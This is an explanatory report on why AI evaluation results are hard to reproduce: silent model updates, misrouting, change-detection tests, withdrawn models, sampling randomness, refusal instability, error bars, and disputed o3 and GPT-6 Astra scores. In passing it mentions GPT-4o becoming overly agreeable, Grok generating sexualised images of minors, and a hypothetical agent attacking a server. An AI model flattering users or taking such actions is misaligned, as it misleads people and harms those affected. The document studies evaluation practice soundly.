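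Chen and colleagues knew which snapshots they were comparing, but a customer who uses an alias may not know which version they are using. OpenAI, for instance, had three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the name without a date could refer to a different one after each release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

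In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found the model had become far too agreeable, and reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

A provider can also alter the system prompt or the filters without changing the weights. In three incidents on the social network X in 2025, rogue employees or faulty updates had altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States demanded action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem. Without that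 information, an outsider cannot run the same test before and after the fix.

Companies that host other developers' open-weight models have a further reason to change them, because quantised weights are cheaper to run. They may also send requests to a different model. On 29 January 2026, for example, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. It announced the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher who had not read it would have attributed the new model's answers to the old one.

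Some services have a fallback, a second model that answers when the first is unavailable or when a filter stops a request from reaching it. A score obtained with a fallback reflects both models. The effect is small if the fallback answers one question in a hundred on a coding test, but on a test made up of forbidden requests, a filter might divert most of the prompts, so the score would mainly describe the fallback model. To repeat such a test, an evaluator would need to know the rule for diverting requests, the exact version of both models and, ideally, which model gave each answer.

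Changes can also happen by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected its Claude models for several weeks. On 5 August 2025 the company began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software discard the most probable next token.

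The model names stayed the same throughout, and the risk of misrouting depended on where a customer bought access. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a long test conversation could run almost entirely on the wrong server.

Anthropic's own checks, which include safety evaluations, missed the faults, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company does not report whether the faults affected refusals, but such an effect would be hard to notice. Suppose a model normally gives forbidden answers to 2% of test prompts, but to 10% on the wrong servers. In a test of 500 prompts, if 16% of requests go to those servers, the expected number of forbidden answers rises from 10 to about 16, which an evaluator might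 just notice. If only 0.8% go there, it rises by less than one.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if a later reader can trace the model's name to the configuration that the evaluator tested. They checked whether OpenAI's own labels make this possible. OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the setup behind an answer. None of the six model names they observed, including those of dated snapshots, was stable enough to meet their definition in 69,600 observations over two months. A new fingerprint does not prove that the model's behaviour changed, since it may reflect different serving software or hardware.

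### Detecting a change from the outputs

Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help by comparing samples of a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this and uses it to check whether companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models were running the weights Meta had published.

The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 Wikipedia passages for the model to continue. She collects ten answers to each prompt from the provider and ten from a reference copy that she runs herself. She then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. Let *A* be the average count for two reference answers, *B* the average for two answers from the provider, and *C* the average for one of each. The distance between the two samples is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

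If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *A* is 20, *B* is 24 and *C* is 18, the distance is 8. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester pools the answers to each prompt, splits them randomly into two groups and calculates the distance again. She repeats this many times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance of 8 or more, she concludes that the provider's answers come from a different distribution.

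Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, by quantising them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model offered by a particular company, at a cost of no more than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. The tests allowed for both of the usual numerical precisions, so the choice between them does not explain the differences.

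All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On one set of prompts, its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, but this result calls for some caution because Liang co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this and report that no provider saw the results before publication. They have also released their code and a dataset, so others can repeat the analysis.

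Outsiders don't have reference weights for a closed model, so a tester has to compare new answers with ones she collected earlier from the same API. She can therefore detect only changes that happened after she started collecting. She cannot tell from the test whether her first sample came from the version in the system card.

Regular monitoring requires a cheaper method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that third parties rarely monitor APIs, because customers assume that the model behind a provider's fixed version name stays the same. Where an API returns the probabilities of output tokens, requesting a single token can reveal even one step of fine-tuning, but many APIs do not return these probabilities.

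In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do something similar with text alone. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens, A and B, are almost exactly tied. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by *d*, and no other token is close. At temperature *T*, the software picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)). When *d* is zero, each token appears half the time. If *T* is 0.001 and a small change to the model raises *d* to 0.01, A appears 99.995% of the time. On an ordinary prompt where *d* is already 1, the same change has no visible effect.

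Near-ties are easy to find. The tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first word. She then sends each of those prompts 50 times to get a reference sample. Later she sends five of them again, three times each, and checks whether both words still appear. With a two-way tie, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. If the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening on all five is about one in a thousand.

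Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, the redirected Mistral model. At the prices they paid, even hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year on average. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token the model produces. This seriously limits its use in safety work, since several leading developers hide the raw reasoning of their most capable models.

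### What a detected change means

A statistical difference in outputs can arise even when a provider has not swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers also alter outputs through default system prompts and undocumented sampling settings. It proposes distinguishing the two cases by looking for a few answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. Sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model produces such answers, whereas default prompts and sampling settings tend to shift all the answers somewhat.

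A difference also doesn't show that the model has become more dangerous. On a set of programming problems, the distances Gao and colleagues measured between providers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the providers differed in accuracy. They also found that fine-tuning a model on code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. A test this sensitive can flag an update that doesn't affect safety.

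A model can also pass while its safety has changed a great deal. If a provider removed a filter that acted only on questions about nerve agents, continuations of Wikipedia articles would look the same as before. A tester could include such questions among her prompts, but she would still detect only changes that affect the answers to those prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider who tunes a new version to give the old answers to the prompts testers are likely to use. They present this as a possible threat and do not claim that any provider has done it.

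These methods are therefore most useful for deciding when to test again. An evaluator can run a cheap check every day and, when it detects a change, rerun a safety evaluation that is too expensive to run daily. She can also rerun the evaluation at fixed intervals in case the check misses something.

### Withdrawn models

Statistical tests cannot help once a provider has switched a model off. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days' notice that it would withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated at the time that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them through a special access programme. Replication remained possible, but only with the company's permission.

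Providers have since given more warning, but not always enough for research. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time for a customer to adapt a product, but a journal may take longer to review a paper, and a reviewer who doubts a result may be unable to rerun the experiment.

Published studies of OpenAI's models have proved hard to reproduce, although the withdrawal of models is only one of several causes. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 papers presented at two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five of these packages were complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. The other 13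 lacked material needed for replication, so they would have failed even if OpenAI had kept every model online.

Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers include an open model as a baseline. In a safety evaluation, this could help researchers tell whether the model or the test has changed. Suppose a closed model's rate of forbidden answers rises from 2% to 6% in a later run, while a saved open-weight model stays at 5%. The prompts and the judge have probably stayed the same, and the closed system has probably changed. But the baseline cannot replace a closed model that has been withdrawn.

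Anthropic addressed part of this problem in November 2025 by promising to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models restricts research on them. It also said it was exploring whether to keep some models publicly available after retirement, but it did not promise this for all of them.

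If a company keeps a withdrawn model's weights, the model can be tested again later, but outsiders can run it only if the company gives them access. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow with the number of models it serves. It could limit this cost by loading an old model only when a researcher needs to check a result. Repeating a test of the complete system would also require the old system prompt, filters and serving software, which a promise to keep the weights does not cover.

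Anthropic has promised to keep an unreleased snapshot only if it gets significant use inside the company. The promise may therefore also leave out some of the versions that matter most for checking system cards, such as the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the UK AI Security Institute tested.

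## Repeated runs of one model: how far answers vary

A tester who sends the same prompt twice to an unchanged model snapshot can get two different answers. Most of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the software picks words, and some from the way servers do arithmetic. An outside tester whose result differs from the company's therefore has to work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

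### How the software picks the next word

At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. The software divides each score *s* by the temperature *T* and turns the results into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of e^(*s*/*T*) over all tokens.

Suppose a model is about to answer a request that it ought to refuse, and only three first words have any real chance.

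| First word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "Sure" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "Here" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "Sorry", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Sure", and a higher one gives "Here". A second run with the same seed gets the same draws. If the first draw is 0.70, the answer begins with "Sure" at temperature 1 but with "Sorry" at temperature 0.5, where any number below 0.867 gives "Sorry". The seed is therefore of little use to an outsider who doesn't also know the temperature.

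The model adds the chosen word to the text and computes its next scores from the result. An answer that begins with "Sure" will probably continue very differently from one that begins with "Sorry", so a single draw can determine whether the judge counts the answer as a refusal.

At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely next token instead of sampling, so the answer begins with "Sorry". The random seed has no effect, and in theory every run should produce the same text.

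### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

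The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the two texts diverge from there.

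Thinking Machines Lab disputes the explanation engineers often give for why answers vary between runs, which is that the many processors inside a graphics chip can finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got the same result every time. It found that the operations a language model uses to produce text also give identical results when repeated in this way.

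The number of requests that the server handles together does vary. To save time, a server groups requests from many users into a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. A tester can't control how many other people are using the service, so the result looks random to her.

To fix this, the lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the new software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the lab improved one part of it.

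LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Someone who runs an open-weight model herself can therefore get identical answers on repeated runs, as long as she keeps the same hardware and software versions. A customer of a closed model depends on the provider to offer such a mode.

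### From different wording to different decisions

Differences in wording between runs matter little if the answers all give the same facts. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this variation in wording for two models: gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves through its API, and llama3.1-8b, a small open-weight model that Nicholson ran locally. Nicholson used 125 everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, and ran 100 of them 30 times each and the other 25 prompts 20 times each, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

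The main measure was the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, so almost every run produced a different answer. When Nicholson substituted synonyms or rephrased the request at temperature zero, the ratio rose to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.27 for llama3.1-8b.

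Nicholson interprets a score of 0.24 to mean that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time. The score is easier to understand as roughly seven distinct answers in 30 runs. Even a perfectly consistent model would score 1/30, or 0.03, because it still gives one distinct answer.

The study would be hard to repeat exactly. Nicholson calls the second model llama3.1-8b but once describes it as the Llama 3 8B base model, which is a different model. Nicholson also reports fixing the seeds across runs, yet nearly every answer at 0.7 was new, which should not happen if each run started from the same seed.

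Nicholson excluded runs in which a model refused, so the results do not measure how stable refusals are. *The Instability of Safety* tests this with 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Four open-weight models answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

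| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 runs offer more chances for a change than five.

Decisions were much more stable than wording. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests, but its label changed for 9.2%. Llama gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of requests, and its label changed for 5.1%.

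Some of the label changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical answers differently for nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 changes at temperature zero were therefore measurement errors. The share of requests that changed label also depended on the scoring rule. It averaged 24.9% across all 20 runs, but falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

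The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. An average over all topics could therefore be a poor guide to how consistently a model refuses questions about one topic, such as nerve agents.

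The paper's estimate that a single attempt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts is for Llama 3.1 8B, with all four temperatures pooled. At a fixed temperature, one run disagreed with the majority of five runs on 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. The majority is a lenient standard for safety, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer in six of 20 runs would count as refused. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and the largest commercial models may be more or less stable.

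### What customers can still set

An outsider can match a company's temperature only if the provider lets her set it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, top-p or top-k, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. Requests sent through OpenRouter with these values still succeed, but the values have no effect. A researcher could set the temperature to zero, see no error message and report a setting that was never used.

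Anthropic instead lets customers control reasoning effort. Its developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The default effort is high for Fable 5.1 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a researcher who tests both at default settings compares them at different effort levels. The computation allowed per question also complicates the disputed mathematics score of OpenAI's o3.

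Customers see little of a model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 5, the reasoning field is empty unless the customer requests a summary, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. An evaluator looking for signs of deception would have to rely on this summary and the final answer, while the company can search the full reasoning.

These limits differ between providers and change with each release. Anthropic's *Models overview* already recommends Fable 5.2 for the most demanding work. A tester should therefore save the provider's documentation with her results, because the page may later describe different settings.

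### The number of attempts is part of the claim

Since testers often cannot remove the variation, they have to measure it by running each prompt several times. The figure they publish depends on how they count failures. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a forbidden answer each time it receives a certain prompt, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. Testers could accurately report either that this model fails 3% of the time on that prompt or that it failed during testing, but the two descriptions would leave readers with very different impressions.

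If the chance of some result is *p* on each independent attempt, the average rate is *p*, however many attempts the tester makes. The chance of getting the result at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of getting it every time is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 50%, for example, the chance of getting the result at least once in ten attempts is about 99.9%, and the chance of getting it all ten times is about 0.1%.

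| Average rate | At least once in ten attempts | Every time in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | Practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 97% | Practically 100% | 74% |

The right measure depends on the safety claim. When a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, counting any success is the cautious choice, because a model that manages a task once in ten attempts has the ability. For this kind of claim, OpenAI allowed o1 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge. If the claim is that an agent always stops when told to, the relevant measure is success every time. An agent that obeys 97% of the time has only a 74% chance of passing ten tests in a row. The average rate is the right measure for estimating how many harmful answers a service will produce in a million requests.

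The overall average is not enough to convert one measure into another, as the earlier example of 500 prompts showed. The conversion requires results for each prompt, and the attempts must be independent. Fifty runs with the same seed may not be, because they may all produce the same answer.

A company that picks the measure after seeing the results can choose a favorable one. Publishing only the best of several runs has a similar effect. The same concern arises with the 27 private versions that Meta tried on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

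### Error bars

The standard error of a measured rate is how far it typically differs from the true rate by chance. For *n* independent pass-or-fail results with a rate of *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. If 10 of 500 prompts fail, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points and the interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%.

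This formula is unreliable when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. The interval of 1.1% to 3.6% given earlier for the same result comes from the Wilson method, which works better with small counts. If all 500 answers are acceptable, the simple formula gives an error of zero, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The error then comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. The squared standard error is (Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of answers per question, Var(*x*) is the variance between questions in their true average scores,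 and σ² is the average variance between answers to the same question.

Extra runs reduce only the σ² term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Getting two answers to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and getting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions. Treating ten answers to each of 500 prompts as 5,000 independent results would make the tester's figure look more precise than it is.

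Related questions can also make a score look more precise than it is. Miller gives results for Anthropic models on DROP, a capability benchmark with several questions about each passage of text. Treating all the questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raises it to 1.34. A safety test can have this problem too, for instance if the tester writes twenty versions of one forbidden request.

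*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, avoided claiming that one thing causes another when the data showed only a correlation. Each model answered 60 times in an academic setting and 60 times when asked for practical advice. All four were cautious in at least 91.7% of academic answers and at most 18.3% of practical ones. The 60 answers came from only six scenarios, so they provide less information than answers to 60 separate scenarios would. This hardly weakens the evidence for such a large drop, but it would make a five-point gap very uncertain.

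Some testers lower the temperature to make results steadier. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature, because it can change the average as well as the variation. In the three-word example, the model begins with "Sure" or "Here" in a third of runs at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero. A test at zero would give very steady results and miss all of these openings. For the same reason, testers who want to know what ordinary customers get lose less than it may seem when they can't control the temperature.

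When a provider reveals token probabilities and the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability itself as the score. One query would show the 33.5% chance of "Sure" or "Here". This method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Models usually do badly on many of the same questions, so much of the variation cancels out. Without such checks, a ranking can look much more reliable than it is. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, which is not a safety measure. It then recalculated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts. The worst model stayed last in 99% of resamples, but the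 top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

Some companies now publish part of what Miller asks for. Anthropic, for example, reported a standard error of 2.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another capability benchmark.

### When a replication succeeds

An outsider's result can reasonably count as replicating the company's if the two agree within their stated uncertainty. If the standard errors are SE₁ and SE₂, the results should normally differ by no more than 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two runs of 500 prompts with failure rates near 2%, that limit is about 1.7 percentage points.

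Small tests meet this standard too easily because their error bars are wide. With 500 prompts on each side, the true failure rate would have to rise from 2% to about 5% before the outsider had an 80% chance of noticing. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, she would need about 3,800 prompts on each side. Comparing results prompt by prompt would reduce these numbers somewhat. She should report the smallest difference her test could reliably detect. Otherwise a company could cite a 50-prompt test as confirmation even though the test had almost no chance of contradicting the claim.

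Exact repetition still matters when the claim concerns a single event. If an agent attacks a server in one run out of 1,000, an investigator will want to recreate that run and then change one condition at a time to find the cause. Another 1,000 random runs might not include an attack. Exact repetition also helps to check a saved transcript. If an investigator repeats the run with the same weights, settings and software, on a server whose results don't depend on batch size, a mismatch means that something differs from what the company reported. Statistical tests would need many samples to detect that difference.

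An exact repeat of a run reproduces whatever luck affected the original, so a thousand identical answers give no more information about a failure rate than one. Where the software allows it, a tester can use a different seed for each run and publish the full list of seeds. Others can then recreate any run exactly, and the whole set still shows how much the answers vary.

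## The o3 mathematics score: 25 percent claimed, about 10 percent in an independent test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, measured a score of about 10%. These scores measure capability rather than safety, but the same causes can produce the same gap in a test for a dangerous ability, where the lower score would be the reassuring one.

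### The claim and the retest

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December in a livestream called "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded that the company offered early access only to safety researchers and planned a release shortly after the end of January. The exact score was 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said o3 got this result "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers.

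OpenAI's December material also contained a lower score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out on LessWrong that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two figures, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The lower figure matched Epoch's later result, but the headlines were about the higher one.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch published its result two days later (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Chance can't explain the difference between the two scores. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for a score of 10% on Epoch's 290 problems, and about 3.2 points for 25.2% on the 180 problems that OpenAI apparently used. The 15-point gap is about four times the combined standard error.

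### What could explain the gap

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation or a different set of problems. The model had also changed.

The difference in problem sets can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. Even if Epoch's 290 problems included all of those 180 and the December model would have failed the other 110, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is above the roughly 10% that Epoch measured. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2% (45 is 25.0% and 46 is 25.6%), so OpenAI's figure may be an average over several runs, or the set may not have had exactly 180 problems.

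Strong evidence that the model changed comes from a different benchmark, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, had tested o3 on it for the December event. The foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computation available. The December version had scored 76% at its lower compute level and 88% at its higher one. The released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness.

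These puzzle scores don't show how much the change of model affected the mathematics score. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles and said it had not trained the released version directly on them. Some of the drop in puzzle scores may therefore come from this difference in training.

ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high effort, but the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right. If the missing answers count as wrong, as they did at medium effort, the score is about 30%. The foundation kept the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first were also the easier ones.

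More computation improved the December model's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. For FrontierMath, we have Chen's remark but no token count from OpenAI. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit tenfold to the current one million tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out. The limit when it tested o3 was therefore probably about 100,000.

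The best evidence about the test setup comes from o3-mini. Epoch tested the released o3-mini at high effort and got 11%, close to OpenAI's lower figure for that model and far below its higher one. If both of OpenAI's figures came from the same o3-mini, differences in harness and compute can together produce a gap as large as the one between them. Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what produced the higher scores. He listed extreme compute, tools, the harness and majority voting among several attempts as possible explanations, and was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

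The table lists the known o3 scores. OpenAI's lower figure appears under "ordinary setup" on the assumption that it came from a test with less computation or a simpler harness.

| Model | Ordinary setup | OpenAI's high-compute setup |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | 10% or less (OpenAI) | 25.2% (OpenAI) |
| o3, April 2025 | About 10% (Epoch AI) | Unknown |

On this reading, most of the gap comes from the setup, because the December model also scored about 10% or less without the heavy computation. This seems the most likely explanation, but an outsider cannot confirm it. Epoch could measure the released o3's score under Epoch's own conditions. With OpenAI's harness and budget, it could also have tested the released o3 under OpenAI's setup. To check whether the 25.2% was repeatable, it would have needed the December model.

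A new attempt would also have to use an old edition of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The current collection differs from both the 180-problem and 290-problem sets, and both 2025-era scores are probably based partly on faulty questions.

### OpenAI's funding of the benchmark

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI disclosed this only on the day OpenAI announced o3. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch was still completing the holdout set when it published this explanation, after the o3 announcement.

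Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission shortly before the o3 event. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency from the start.

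The Decoder reports that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The test could reveal memorisation if a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, but it would miss a small advantage, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

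No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the gap can be explained without its access to the problems. Epoch was free to publish results for any model, and it published a low score for its sponsor's model. But Epoch cannot share the problems and solutions without OpenAI's written permission, so anyone who wants to check Epoch's work needs permission from the company whose score is in dispute.

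### One model, two harnesses: GPT-6 Astra

The evaluator itself published two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a test of capability rather than safety, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. These features carry the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condense long conversations into summaries (OpenAI calls this compaction).

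| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
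| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less. An outsider who copied the model name, the effort setting and even the amount spent could therefore still get a score 36 points away from OpenAI's.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and will report both from now on. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter measures what Astra can do with the features its maker built for it. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own reporting did this too. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard harness scores, 62.7% and 7.8%.

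OpenAI's headline score was also the highest of six scores. Fortune (2026) found that a draft of the launch post gave 98.6% and the live version 99.99%. The draft figure equals ARC Prize's score at maximum effort, and the final one is close to its score at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher-scoring setting. The company told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

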